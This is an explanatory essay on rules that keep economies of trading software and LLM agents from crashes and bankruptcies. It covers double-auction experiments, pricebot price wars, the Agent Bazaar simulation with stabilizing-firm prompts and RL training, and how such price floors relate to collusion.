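# Designing rules that keep economies of autonomous agents from crashes and bankruptcies

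## What an agent economy is and what counts as its failure

An agent economy is a group of software agents that trade goods, services, assets or credit with one another or with people. A software agent is a program that takes in information, chooses an action and carries it out without asking its owner each time. A simple trading agent may follow a single rule, such as "cut the price by 1% if nothing sold today". An LLM agent uses a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text, to read a description of the market and write an order.

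A household might tell an agent to keep the fridge full. The agent compares milk prices at several shops and buys some. Each shop runs an agent that sets its prices, and the wholesaler runs one that decides how much credit each shop gets. Even if each agent follows instructions that look sensible to its owner, every shop in town can still become insolvent. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes a more ambitious agent economy, in which personal AI assistants bid on their users' behalf for shared resources such as computing power and access to datasets.

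Researchers mostly study such economies in agent-based models, which are simulations that specify individuals' rules and compute what their interaction produces. The modeller specifies how a shop sets prices, how a household chooses and how much cash everyone starts with, then runs the program. Each execution is called a run, and its seed is the number that fixes the random draws so that anyone can repeat it. Any crash results from the agents' interaction, not from an instruction to crash.

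Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* that in a traditional agent-based model, the agents are instruments and the economy is the object of study. The modeller knows the agents' rules exactly because he or she wrote them. But with an LLM agent, the modeller writes only a prompt and has to find out by experiment what rule the model in effect follows. Many LLM studies therefore place the model in a market that economists already understand well and observe what it does.

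### How far agents trade in 2026

Outside simulations, LLM agents did little significant trading by the middle of 2026, at least in British finance. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reports that the committee, which monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, found little evidence that firms were using advanced AI for core decisions such as underwriting loans and insurance, or in core trading and investment. One main reason was that firms judged these systems so hard to interpret and predict that the risks outweighed the benefits in important uses.

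The committee did not expect this to last, because it judged that risks would probably increase as firms deployed more advanced AI. It asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets. It argued that a firm that deploys an agent collects the profit, while everyone in the market is harmed if prices become more prone to sharp moves. The firm can therefore have an incentive to deploy an agent that the public would be better off without.

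Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, gave a similar picture at the end of June in *Agents of change* (2026). She reported that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. Shopping agents have mainly recommended products while people completed the purchase, though technology firms, payment systems and merchants are working to automate that last step. Her examples of what may come include agents refilling the fridge. The Bank's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) of July deals with AI mainly as a source of cyber risk, stretched share prices and growing debt, which is a different subject.

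These findings concern advanced AI. Older and simpler trading algorithms have been common for years and took part in the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. The finding of "little evidence" comes from surveys and market contacts that mostly reach regulated firms, so it is less reliable for unregulated traders. Still, almost everything known about economies of LLM agents comes from experiments with virtual money.

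### Bankruptcies, cascades and crashes

Three things can go wrong in such an economy, and a rule that prevents one of them may do nothing about the others.

One agent can go bankrupt, meaning it exits because it cannot meet its costs or debts. In most simulations, this happens when its cash falls below zero. If a shop's agent prices milk below the wholesale price for long enough, the shop closes and its rivals carry on.

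Bankruptcies can also form a cascade, a chain in which one agent's failure or forced action causes the next. The closed shop leaves its bill unpaid, the wholesaler runs short of cash and calls in its credit to the other shops, and some of those close too. In February 2026 a British mortgage lender, Market Financial Solutions Limited, defaulted. The Bank of England's committee said this echoed the defaults of Tricolor and First Brands Group the previous autumn, and listed weaknesses that such cases shared, including high leverage (assets large relative to a firm's own capital, because it has borrowed) and weak underwriting. These defaults are a cluster with similar causes, and would be a cascade only if one had helped to cause another. The distinction matters for design because cutting the links between firms would stop a cascade but not a cluster.

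Finally, prices can crash while everyone stays solvent. A crash is a fall in prices, trade or the number of solvent participants that the market's own dynamics drive or amplify, so a large enough cascade of bankruptcies is also a crash. The market for gilts, which are British government bonds, came close to such a crash without bankruptcies in March 2026. After war broke out in the Middle East, the yield on two-year gilts rose by a percentage point as their prices fell. Several hedge funds that had borrowed to hold similar positions unwound them, cutting their net borrowing against gilts by £19 billion, or 21%. In July the Bank of England's committee concluded that this selling had amplified the price moves, but that the market had absorbed it and kept functioning.

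The fall was amplified, but whether it was a crash depends on how large a fall must be, which the definition leaves open. A study that counts every amplified fall will report many more crashes than one that counts only those that stop trading, so crash rates from two simulations cannot be compared until both thresholds are known.

Crashes and bankruptcies also need different remedies, which can conflict. Requiring every agent to hold more cash will prevent many bankruptcies, but well-funded agents can still drive a price down if they all sell on the same signal. Stopping trade for an hour halts the fall in price, but it also prevents agents from selling assets to pay debts due within that hour.

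### Why some agents should fail

Bankruptcy is useful in an agent economy because it takes money and decisions away from strategies that lose. A designer could prevent every bankruptcy by topping up agents that run short or by forbidding anything risky, but the economy would then lose this benefit.

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, built a system that depends on this. Each agent is a language model with its own prompt, a condition for waking up, a fixed bid and a balance of virtual money. At every step of a task, the agents whose conditions are met bid for the right to act. The highest bidder acts, pays its bid to the agent that acted just before it, and keeps any reward from that step. An agent can therefore earn money by finishing a job or by leaving it in a state for which the next agent will pay a lot.

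Every agent pays rent between tasks. The program then deletes all agents with a balance below zero and replaces them, often with a version of the bankrupt agent whose prompt has been rewritten to correct whatever went wrong. The program also makes slightly altered copies of the richest agents. Each new agent gets a bid just above those of its competitors, so it is guaranteed to win the first auction it is eligible for and be tested at least once.

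On a set of questions about company filings, the full system averaged 52.5% correct, compared with 45.0% for a single agent with access to all the tools. Without the step that replaces bankrupt agents with amended ones, the system averaged 26.0%. In mathematics, the headline figure of 57.0% that Qi and colleagues report is from their best run. The average was 43.9%, below the 51.9% of one unrestricted agent. Agents can also fail too easily. When Qi and colleagues multiplied the rent by ten, the average in mathematics fell to 41.8%.

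This is decent evidence that turnover helps, but the comparison does not separate the benefit of deleting bad agents from that of writing better ones. Failure also does unusually little harm in this setting. The agents owe one another nothing, so a deletion leaves no unpaid creditor, and no person loses savings when a prompt disappears. In the town with the milk, the wholesaler loses money and the shopkeeper is out of work. The case for letting agents fail is good as long as each failure does little harm and does not cause others, and it weakens as agents take on debts to each other. A sensible target is therefore to keep cascades and crashes very rare and tolerate a modest rate of individual bankruptcies.

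### Rules for agents and controls on markets

A designer can use behavioural rules and market controls. A behavioural rule is a constraint on or instruction to a single agent, such as never to sell below cost. A market control is a constraint that the trading venue or a regulator imposes on all participants, such as a trading halt. In her speech, Breeden raised a possible behavioural rule, writing public policy objectives into what agents try to achieve, and a possible market control, market-wide switches that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

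The classic experiment on how much a simple constraint can do uses a double auction, the mechanism behind most of the world's big centralised exchanges. Buyers post bids and sellers post asks. The exchange rejects a new bid unless it beats the current highest bid. If the new bid is also below the lowest ask, it becomes the highest bid. If it reaches the lowest ask, the trade happens immediately at the ask price. The same rules apply to asks in reverse.

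In the market that Struski and colleagues used, for example, eleven buyers and eleven sellers can each trade one unit per round. Each has a private reservation price, the most a buyer can profitably pay or the least a seller can profitably accept. On both sides these prices run from 75 cents to 3.25 dollars in steps of 25 cents. Supply meets demand at a price of 2 dollars, with six trades. The largest possible total gain from trade is 7.50 dollars, and allocative efficiency is the share of that gain that the traders realise. The sixth trade pairs a buyer and a seller who both value the good at 2 dollars, so it adds nothing, and five trades can be fully efficient.

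In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder asked how much of this efficiency depends on clever traders. They ran five double-auction markets with people and then with programs that named prices at random. One version could name any price in the permitted range, while the other could not buy above its own value or sell below its own cost. Neither remembered or learned anything. Averaged over the five markets, people realised about 98% of the possible gains, unconstrained random traders about 78% (just under half in their worst market), and random traders barred from loss-making trades about 99%.

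A little algebra explains most of the jump. Suppose a buyer values a good at $v$, the seller's cost is $c$, and they trade at price $p$. The buyer gains $v - p$ and the seller gains $p - c$. Together they gain

$$(v - p) + (p - c) = v - c,$$

whatever the price. If $v$ is 1 dollar and $c$ is 3 dollars, the trade destroys 2 dollars, and at any price at least one side must lose. The ban requires $c \le p \le v$, which is possible only when $v \ge c$, so it removes every trade that destroys value. The auction does the rest, since buyers with high values tend to make the high bids and sellers with low costs the low asks, and the exchange matches those first.

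So in this market a rule and a mechanism together achieve what one might have credited to intelligence. That is encouraging for anyone designing rules for agents, but it is easy to overgeneralize. Efficiency measures total gains, not who gets them or whether prices are steady, and the constrained random traders' prices varied more than people's did. More importantly, the experimenters gave every trader a fixed value or cost, and no trader bought to resell, borrowed, or looked for weaknesses in the rules. Bubbles and chains of default could not arise, so we cannot learn from the experiment whether a ban on losses would prevent them.

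The ban on losses is also hard to classify, because it is a behavioural rule if an owner builds it into an agent and a market control if the exchange enforces it. With random traders, the results are the same either way. In practice, an exchange knows prices but not traders' private costs, so it usually can't tell a loss-making sale from a profitable one. It can trigger a trading halt using prices it already has, but a ban on losses depends on traders reporting their costs honestly, or on owners installing the rule in their agents and not changing it.

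Struski and colleagues left that gap in an experiment with LLM agents. They prompted their traders not to buy above or sell below their reservation price, but the exchange accepted loss-making offers, so no market control enforced the behavioural rule. The experiment copied one with human traders that the economist Vernon Smith published in 1962. All the traders in a market were copies of one model, and the researchers ran each market ten times, with five rounds each time. Price dispersion in the table is the typical distance of trades from the 2-dollar equilibrium price, as a percentage of that price.

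| Traders | Price dispersion, round 1 | Price dispersion, round 5 | Efficiency across rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith, 1962) | 11.8 | 3.5 | not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6 | 11.7 | 0.79–0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 28.1 | 0.58–0.83 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 15.6 | 0.36–0.67 |

People's prices converged toward the equilibrium. GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest model, was the only one whose prices did the same, and their final dispersion was still about three times that of the human prices. The researchers did not set out to test model size and are cautious about that result. *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs* (Jia and Yuan, 2024) had earlier reported no convergence either, with different models and a cruder way of matching orders.

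GPT-5.4 agents improved on the standing price one cent at a time and mostly refused to trade until the gap between bid and ask had almost vanished. Each round allowed 300 turns among 22 agents, or about fourteen each, and many rounds ended with profitable trades still not made. Unconstrained random traders wasted value on trades that should not have happened, but GPT-5.4 agents wasted it mainly by not trading, which a ban on trading at a loss cannot fix.

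Struski and colleagues concede that the LLM market might have reached equilibrium in a longer round, but answer that a market that takes longer to get there is less efficient in the meantime. That seems right, although it changes the claim from whether LLM markets work to how fast they work. The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks, because it relies on price dispersion in a single series of five human rounds. The experiment does show that good results with people or random traders can't be assumed to hold for LLM agents without a test.

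### The design problem

With these distinctions it is possible to say exactly what a designer of rules is trying to do. Let $P$ be the population: how many agents there are, which strategies or models they run, and what they own and owe. Let $S$ be the set of shocks they may face, with a probability for each, such as a jump in wholesale prices or the sudden exit of a large buyer. Let $F$ be a failure with its threshold stated, $T$ a length of time, and $\delta$ the highest acceptable probability. The problem is to choose a set of rules $R$, made up of behavioural rules, market controls or both, so that

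$$\Pr(F \text{ occurs within } T \mid R, P, S) \le \delta.$$

For the town's shops, $F$ might be "more than a tenth of the shops go bankrupt within one month", $T$ might be five years and $\delta$ one per cent. Repeated simulation can estimate the probability on the left with a known margin of error, but only for the $P$ and $S$ used in the simulation.

The inequality alone is not enough, because a ban on all trade would satisfy it by keeping prices from ever crashing. The designer also has to set a minimum for the gains from trade, and a rule passes only if it meets both conditions.

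The choice of $F$ should also account for the size of the economy. Suppose each agent has a 0.1% chance of going bankrupt within $T$, independently of the others. The chance of at least one bankruptcy is then about 10% among a hundred agents and practically 100% among ten thousand. If a single bankruptcy counts as failure, a large economy will almost certainly fail even when its agents are individually as safe as those in a small simulation that passes. Setting the threshold as a share of the population avoids this particular problem.

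Any bound a designer obtains holds only for the $P$ it was derived for. In the double auctions with LLM agents, the exchange's rules, the reservation prices and the prompt template stayed the same. Only the model changed, and efficiency in the final round fell from 0.91 with GPT-5.4 mini to 0.67 with GPT-5.4.

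## Price wars among selling agents and the rule against selling at a loss

Shops have bills to pay and react to one another, unlike the random traders of 1993, for whom a ban on loss-making trades worked almost perfectly. A shop posts a price, watches its rivals and changes the price when sales drop. It can ruin its rivals and itself by undercutting, which means charging slightly less than the cheapest rival to take that rival's customers.

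Suppose five shops in the town sell identical cartons of milk. A carton costs each shop 50 cents, and no household will pay more than a dollar. A quarter of the households pick a shop at random, and the rest send an agent to find the lowest price. If all five shops charge a dollar, each makes a fifth of the sales and earns 10 cents for every carton sold in town.

Now one shop cuts its price to 99.8 cents. It keeps its fifth of the random shoppers, which is 5% of all households, and gains all the bargain hunters. Its share rises from 20% to 80%, and its profit rises to almost 40 cents per carton sold in town. The other four shops fall to 5% each. The next shop to review its price cuts to 99.6 cents to win the bargain hunters, the one after that cuts to 99.4, and the price keeps falling. Each cut raises the profit of the shop that makes it until another shop responds, which always happens.

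### Price wars among the first pricing agents

In *Shopbots and Pricebots*, Greenwald and Kephart (1999) used these numbers to simulate a market with 1,000 buyers and five sellers. A shopbot is a program that compares prices for a buyer, and a pricebot is one that sets prices for a seller. One of their pricebots was short-sighted. It knew how the buyers behaved and what every rival charged, and it chose the price that would earn the most if no rival reacted.

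With five such sellers the price fell in steps of 0.2 cents until undercutting stopped paying. A shop that gives up on the bargain hunters can charge its random shoppers a full dollar, which earns it 5% of sales at a margin of 50 cents. Undercutting earns 80% of sales at whatever margin is left. The two are equal at a price $p^*$ where

$$0.80\,(p^* - 0.50) = 0.05\,(1.00 - 0.50), \qquad p^* = 0.53125.$$

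The fall from a dollar to 53 cents works out to about 234 cuts. The next shop to change its price then jumps back to a dollar, and the others follow until only the cheapest shop is still charging 53 cents. That shop raises its price to just under a dollar, which still leaves it the cheapest. Another shop undercuts it, and the cycle starts again.

The shops have no set of fixed prices to settle on. If they all charge a dollar, one of them gains by cutting. If one is cheaper than the rest, it gains by moving up to just below them, and then somebody gains by undercutting it. The only symmetric equilibrium, meaning a situation in which all sellers behave alike and none can do better by changing, has each seller drawing its price at random. If $F(p)$ is the chance that a seller draws a price below $p$, every price in the range must earn the same on average:

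$$\left[0.05 + 0.75\,(1 - F(p))^4\right](p - 0.50) = 0.025.$$

The term $(1 - F(p))^4$ is the chance that all four rivals are dearer.

Greenwald and Kephart also tried a pricebot that used no information about buyers or rivals. It kept moving its price in one direction while its own profit rose, and reversed direction when profit fell. The table gives average profit per seller for each unit sold in the whole market. The last column is calculated by adding the unit cost to the profits of all five sellers.

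| How all five sellers set prices | Profit per seller | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from the equilibrium | 0.0255 | 0.63 |
| Best price if no rival reacts | 0.0515 | 0.76 |
| Trial and error on own profit | 0.0841 | 0.92 |
| All fixed at 1 dollar (theoretical limit) | 0.1000 | 1.00 |

So the sellers in an endless price war earned about twice what they would have earned in equilibrium. The least informed sellers did best, because their price wars tended to end and their prices drifted towards a dollar. This helps them stay solvent but makes milk more expensive for buyers.

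A ban on selling below cost would have changed nothing in this market. Prices fall only to about 53 cents before rising again, and the milk costs sellers 50, so no seller makes a loss on a sale. No seller could go bankrupt either, since the model has no fixed costs and no cash balances. If the sellers had owed rent, they would have been most at risk at the end of each cycle. A shop that isn't the cheapest then earns what works out to about 0.16 cents for each carton sold anywhere in town, compared with 2.5 cents when it charges a dollar. Whether it survived would depend on how much cash it had saved and how long the cycle lasted.

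If all sellers use trial and error, as the table might lead their owners to choose, one seller can earn more by switching to short-sighted undercutting. Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald (2000), in *Dynamic pricing by software agents*, tested this in a version of the market where production is free and a cartel, a group of sellers who agree on prices, would earn 0.05 per seller. Five trial-and-error sellers earned 0.0387 each. When one of them switched to undercutting, it earned 0.0690 and the other four fell to 0.0225 each. Once all five had switched, each earned 0.0337, less than at the start. A seller that went back to trial and error alone would have earned even less, because a single trial-and-error seller among four undercutters earned 0.0136.

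This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting but all lose if everyone defects. The dilemma matters for any behavioural rule that owners are free to drop. The rule may make sellers better off as a group and still disappear, because the first owner to abandon it nearly doubles her profit.

Kephart and colleagues found that among sellers who all undercut each other, the one that reprices fastest earns the most, so they expected sellers to compete to reprice ever faster. They estimated the load this might put on shopbots, the services that collect prices. If one bookseller asked a shopbot for a million price comparisons a day and each took 20 seconds, the shopbot would be handling several hundred at any moment, none of which would lead to a sale. If rivals responded by checking every hour and then every ten minutes, requests could pass a billion a day. They proposed charging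 for each price comparison, so that sellers stop repricing when it costs more than it brings in. Such a charge would limit the speed of a price war without requiring anyone to know the sellers' costs.

Their example of a pricebot already in use was the program run by the bookseller Books.com. When a customer asked for a book, and only then, the program set its price slightly below the lowest of three large competitors. If one of those competitors had adopted the same policy, each program would have had to check the other's price before setting its own, and the two could have looped forever. An auction among the booksellers for each customer would avoid that.

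Another remedy is to make sellers look ahead. *Foresight-based pricing algorithms in an economy of software agents* (1998) reports in its summary that even the smallest amount of lookahead could greatly reduce or end price wars.

The survey by Kephart and colleagues shows how this works with Q-learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error what each possible price will earn over time, with later profits counting for less. Against one short-sighted rival, the learner undercut as usual until the rival's price fell to about 0.196, then cut its own price straight to 0.037. The rival responded by jumping to 0.5, the monopoly price, which is what a single seller would charge. Both sellers thus avoided the least profitable part of the cycle. The learner's average profit rose from 0.0892 to 0.1089, and its rival's rose to 0.1076.

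Two learners facing each other did better still, with profits of 0.1254 and 0.1171, and their prices never fell below 0.44. Foresight therefore protects sellers by keeping prices close to what a monopolist would charge. The method was also hard to extend beyond two sellers, because the learner stored its estimates in a table with one dimension per seller, and the table was already too big with three.

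Price wars also depend on what buyers care about. Kephart and colleagues describe a market in which five short-sighted sellers offer goods of different quality and buyers weigh quality against price. When buyers were sensitive enough to price, cyclical price wars broke out, and sellers of the best goods would suddenly cut their prices to join a war among sellers of cheaper goods. An owner who tells a shopping agent only to find the cheapest carton makes the market a little more sensitive to price.

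Buyers do not always gain from the low prices either. In another market that Kephart and colleagues surveyed, brokers chose which categories of news to sell as well as what to charge. During price wars they crowded into the most profitable categories and neglected readers with less popular tastes. Total benefit to consumers often fell, even though the favoured categories had become cheaper.

### Five LLM firms and an instruction to hold the price

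The short-sighted pricebots at least knew their costs and customers exactly. An LLM agent has to work out a price from a written description of the market, and it can sell at a loss by mistake. *Agent Bazaar* is a simulation for studying markets with such agents. Crow (2026) presented it in a Princeton senior thesis in April, and Karten, Crow and Jin published it as a paper in May. The simulation includes a used-car market for studying fraud and a price-war market named The Crash.

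In The Crash, five firms sell one good to 50 consumers for 365 simulated days. Consumers place about 30 orders a day between them, with random variation. Each firm starts with 500 dollars and decides every day how much stock to buy, at 1 dollar a unit, and what to charge. It also pays 2 dollars a day in overhead and a tax of 5% of its cash. If a firm with cash $C$ buys $x$ units and sells $q$ of them at price $p$, its profit for the day is

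$$\pi = pq - cx - f - \tau C,$$

with unit cost $c = 1$, overhead $f = 2$ and tax rate $\tau = 0.05$. A firm whose cash runs out is bankrupt and leaves the market.

The researchers set the discovery limit, the number of sellers that one buyer can compare before buying, to 1, 3 or 5, and made 0, 1, 3 or 5 of the five firms "stabilizing firms". They tested Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4, and ran each setting with three seeds.

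A stabilizing firm is the same language model with extra instructions. Its prompt sets a minimum price equal to unit cost with overhead factored in and forbids selling below it. The instruction for when competitors cut their prices is "DO NOT FOLLOW THEM DOWN. Hold your price." The prompt also limits the firm to buying stock it expects to sell, and includes a record of the past days that scored best on a mix of profit and market health. Because the experiment tests the price floor, the ban on following rivals, the stock rule and the selected memories together, it can't show which of them is responsible for the results.

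With a discovery limit of 3 and no stabilizing firms, 87% of Gemini's firms and 67% of GPT 5.4's went bankrupt. When all five of Gemini's firms were stabilizing, bankruptcies fell below 20% and prices were steady. But with only three stabilizing firms out of five, Gemini's bankruptcy rate was still above 80%, and GPT 5.4's rose from 67% to more than 80%.

Karten, Crow and Jin describe their stabilizing firms as improving outcomes but remaining fragile in harder markets. "Fragile" is too mild a word for GPT 5.4's result at this limit, where more firms went bankrupt with three stabilizing firms in the market than with none. But three runs of five firms make only 15 firms, so 67% is ten bankruptcies and anything above 80% is at least thirteen. Three extra failures could easily be chance. Gemini's drop from thirteen failures to at most two is much harder to explain by chance.

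Prices at the end of these runs look odd for a price war. The table gives the final average price as a multiple of unit cost.

| Model | Limit 1, with stabilizing firms | Limit 3, no stabilizing firms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.46–1.61 | 3.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.55–1.82 | 1.94 |
| GPT 5.4 | 2.57–2.96 | 3.69 |

Where competition was stronger and no stabilizing firms held prices up, Gemini and GPT 5.4 finished with the highest prices because most competitors had gone bankrupt. In most of Gemini's runs without stabilizing firms, a single surviving firm controlled the supply and charged monopoly prices after a period of low ones. In the pricebot cycles, all the sellers survived to start another price war, but here bankruptcy ends the war permanently because no new firms enter. In a real market, prices at three times cost would attract new sellers, so the simulation probably overstates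 how long such a monopoly lasts.

The researchers also report that more stabilizing firms brought prices closer to cost, steadied the volume of trade and reduced volatility. This is a general tendency, but the highest volatility they mention came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a limit of 5 with one stabilizing firm in the market.

### How a firm can fail without ever selling at a loss

Simple arithmetic shows why a price floor kept by only some of the firms may not protect them. If the five firms' prices are fixed and all different, and each buyer checks a random sample of 3 different firms, the limit in this example, and buys from the cheapest, there are ten possible samples. The cheapest firm is in six of them and makes the sale each time. The second cheapest makes the sale in the three samples that include it but not the cheapest. The third cheapest sells only in the one sample made up of the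 three most expensive firms, and the other two firms never sell anything.

| Discovery limit | Cheapest | Second | Third | Fourth | Dearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Now let $k$ of the five firms hold their price while all the others charge less. A stabilizing firm makes a sale only if the buyer's whole sample consists of stabilizing firms. With a discovery limit of $d$, their combined share of sales is

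$$\binom{k}{d} \Big/ \binom{5}{d}.$$

At a limit of 3, this gives stabilizing firms 0% of the orders if there is one such firm, 10% if there are three and 100% if there are five. Three stabilizing firms would share about three orders a day, or one each. To cover 2 dollars of overhead from one sale, a firm has to charge 3 dollars for something that costs it 1. The two undercutters take the other 90% of the orders, and if they sell below cost, every order brings them closer to bankruptcy too. All five firms can fail this way, the undercutters because they lose money on their sales and the stabilizing firms because they sell too little.

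The calculation fits Gemini's results quite well, since the bankruptcy rate stayed above 80% with three stabilizing firms and fell sharply with five. But it is a simplification, because LLM firms change their prices every day and a patient stabilizing firm may win back its customers after the undercutters go bankrupt.

How patient can it afford to be? Take a firm that buys no stock, sells nothing and simply pays its overhead and tax. Its cash after $t$ days is

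$$C_t = 540 \times 0.95^t - 40,$$

which is about 1.55 dollars after day 50 and below zero on day 51. Most of the early damage comes from the tax, which takes 25 dollars on the first day compared with 2 dollars of overhead. Without the tax the firm would last 250 days, still well short of the 365-day run. No real shop pays a twentieth of its bank balance in tax every day, so the speed of these bankruptcies is partly a product of the simulation's settings. The direction isn't. Any firm with fixed costs and no sales runs out of money eventually, however carefully it prices.

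A price floor stops a firm from losing money on each sale, but it doesn't help a firm that fails because it has lost its customers. It may even speed up that failure, because the stabilizing firm's minimum price includes overhead, and overhead per unit rises as sales fall. Ignoring tax, the minimum is $1 + 2/q$ dollars for a firm selling $q$ units a day. That is 1.33 dollars at six sales a day, an equal share of the market, and 3 dollars at one sale a day. A firm that follows the instruction exactly has to raise its price as customers leave, which makes more of them leave.

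This suggests testing a pricing agent for both errors, selling too cheaply and not selling. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) does something like this with a separate framework called Bazaar, in which an LLM merchant makes sealed bids for customers whose preferences it has to infer. The benchmark sorts failing merchants into types that include the "Loser" and the "Underpricer". A price floor could plausibly help an Underpricer, but not a merchant that already loses its auctions.

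The table also suggests that the discovery limit could be used to control the market, since an online marketplace decides how many offers to show each buyer. At a limit of 1, every firm gets a fifth of the orders whatever it charges, so undercutting wins no extra sales. The sales shares show why making prices more visible would worsen the crash, a result Crow calls counterintuitive. But a limit of 1 hurts buyers because they can't compare offers. GPT 5.4's firms took advantage of that by charging more than two and a half times unit cost, even with stabilizing firms in the market.

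If all five firms keep to the price floor, lost sales largely stop being a problem because no one is left to undercut them. The behavioural rule then works much like a market control that forbids everyone to sell below a minimum price, and it also starts to resemble a price-fixing agreement.

### Training a firm instead of instructing it

Karten, Crow and Jin concluded that prompts were not enough, so they trained Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open-weight model with nine billion parameters, using a reinforcement learning method called REINFORCE++. The program has the current model run firms in a batch of simulated markets, scores the results, and adjusts the model to make decisions that led to better scores more likely. A penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its original behaviour.

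Before this, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 500 synthetic examples, each pairing a prompt with an answer in the required format. In the main training, they adjusted only small components added to the model, which had about 1.3% as many parameters as the model itself. They ran 27 rounds of 32 markets each, which took about a day on one high-end graphics processor.

Training followed a curriculum, so the markets got harder as the model did better. While fewer than 60% of firms survived, all five firms in every market were stabilizing ones. Once survival passed 60%, four in ten markets included one ordinary competitor. Above 75%, some markets had two, and above 85%, some had three or four.

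During training, survival rose from 21% to 87%, and prices settled near 2 dollars, twice the unit cost. Survival among the untrained competitors also rose, from 0% to 68%, while the trained firms' survival reached 84% to 99%. Karten, Crow and Jin regard this as their main result, and describe the trained firm as an anchor whose steady price stops the undercutting before it spreads. If they are right, this is encouraging for owners, because the firms that held their price survived more often than the firms around them, whereas in the simple calculation above they were the first to fail.

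Some of the improvement may come from easier conditions, though, because the training markets lasted 32 days instead of 365. With the main experiment's starting cash, overhead and tax, a firm that did nothing would, by simple arithmetic, still have about 65 dollars on day 32, so overhead and tax alone could not have bankrupted it by then. Only 21% of the untrained model's firms survived, so the others must have lost money by selling below cost or buying stock they could not sell. Training seems to have corrected those mistakes, but that does not show that the trained firm would survive a year in which undercutters took most of its customers.

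For the same reason, the 87% can't be compared with the results for instructions. The tests of instructions used Gemini, Claude and GPT 5.4 in markets that lasted a full year, while the test of training used Qwen in markets that lasted a month. A fair comparison would test both instructions and training on the same model, in markets of the same length.

The researchers also say that the model can keep a market stable when competitors outnumber it. They cite the fact that it reached the stage with three stabilizing firms out of five by the fifteenth round, but three out of five is a majority. The rise from 0% for untrained firms is also hard to interpret, because the curriculum included no untrained firms while survival was below 60%, as it was when training began.

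A more basic worry is that the opponents never learned. They were frozen copies of the original Qwen model, so the trained firm faced only one fixed style of competition. If a firm reliably charges 2 dollars, a rival that works this out can charge 1.99 and take its customers. In the pricebot experiments, a single undercutter among four trial-and-error sellers earned three times as much as each of them. Karten, Crow and Jin acknowledge that they did not test the model against agents that keep adapting, and suggest self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself that are also improving. Until somebody does that, the training result is good evidence that a model can learn to hold its price among naive competitors, but only weak evidence that it could do so against competitors that try to exploit it.

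### The Economic Alignment Score

To compare models, Karten, Crow and Jin combined their measurements from both markets into an Economic Alignment Score. It averages four parts, for stability, integrity (resistance to fraud), welfare and profitability, after dividing each by the best result that any tested model achieved. For a model $m$,

$$\text{EAS}(m) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} \frac{S_i(m)}{\max_j S_i(j)}.$$

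Their trained model ranked first of 20 with a score of 0.79, up from 0.47 before training. Hermes 3 405B, which is 45 times its size, scored 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.60 and GPT 5.4 scored 0.38. Larger models didn't reliably score higher, since Mistral 7B reached 0.57 and Hermes 4 405B only 0.18. The researchers infer that economic alignment is independent of general capability, but parameter count is a crude measure of capability, particularly across models from different developers and years.

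Dividing by the best result makes every score depend on who else took part, which the researchers say they intended. A new participant can even reverse the ranking of two models that have not changed, as an invented example shows. Suppose models A and B are equal on integrity and welfare. A has 0.5 for stability and 0.3 for profitability, while B has 0.4 for both. After division, A's two parts add up to 1.75 and B's to 1.80, so B ranks higher. Then a third model arrives with a profitability of 0.8 and very poor stability. A's parts now add up to 1.375 and B's to 1.30, so A ranks higher. A regulator would have to fix the comparison group before using such a score as a pass mark.

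Swarms' *Open Agent Bazaar*, a software vendor's reimplementation of the simulation, appears to count firms' survival twice in its score. It computes stability as the share of firms that survive multiplied by one minus normalised price volatility, and its documentation describes welfare as market survival and consumer surplus, the gap between what buyers would have paid and what they did pay. The formula that Karten, Crow and Jin published does not include survival in welfare, though survival still affects more than one part of their score indirectly, because a bankrupt firm stops earning profits.

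The vendor's stability formula also warrants some caution. If only 21% of firms survive, the formula's product can't exceed 0.21, yet the researchers report a stability of 0.39 for the untrained model. The two figures may come from different runs, or the researchers may have used a different formula. Swarms does not include the training or the trained model, and its documentation reports no replication of the results. Its default price-war run lasts 15 days, and a firm with no customers would use up less than 60% of its starting cash in that time.

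Karten, Crow and Jin say they computed the score on hard settings, meaning those with at most three stabilizing firms and a discovery limit of at least 1. The second condition excludes nothing because 1 was the lowest limit they tested, so "hard" includes markets in which buyers cannot compare prices. The trained model had an advantage over the other 19 because its training used the same two simulated markets that produced the scores.

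## Price floors, cartels and the regulation of collusion

The instructions that saved most of Gemini's firms were for every seller to price above cost and not to follow a rival's price cuts. If the owners of the five milk shops met and agreed to do the same, they would be running a cartel. If they put the same terms in their agents' prompts without meeting, buyers would pay the same prices. A rule meant to prevent bankruptcies could therefore work by overcharging buyers, depending on how its prices compare with what independent sellers would charge.

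### Competitive, collusive and monopoly prices

Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs each of them 40 dollars a unit. When they put $Q$ units on sale between them, the price settles at

$$P = 100 - \frac{Q}{2}.$$

If competition drives the price down to cost, buyers pay the competitive price of 40 dollars and take 120 units. A monopolist would maximise its profit, $(P - 40)\,Q$, by selling 60 units at 70 dollars, and would earn 1,800 dollars. If two shops choose their quantities independently, the price ends up in between, at 60 dollars. Each shop sells 40 units and earns 800 dollars, and neither can earn more by changing only its own quantity.

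If the two sellers each cut output to 30 units, they would split the monopoly profit and earn 900 dollars each. A collusive price is a price that sellers keep above the level they would reach independently, either by agreement or because each expects the others to retaliate against a price cut. In this example, any price above 60 dollars, up to the monopoly price of 70, is collusive.

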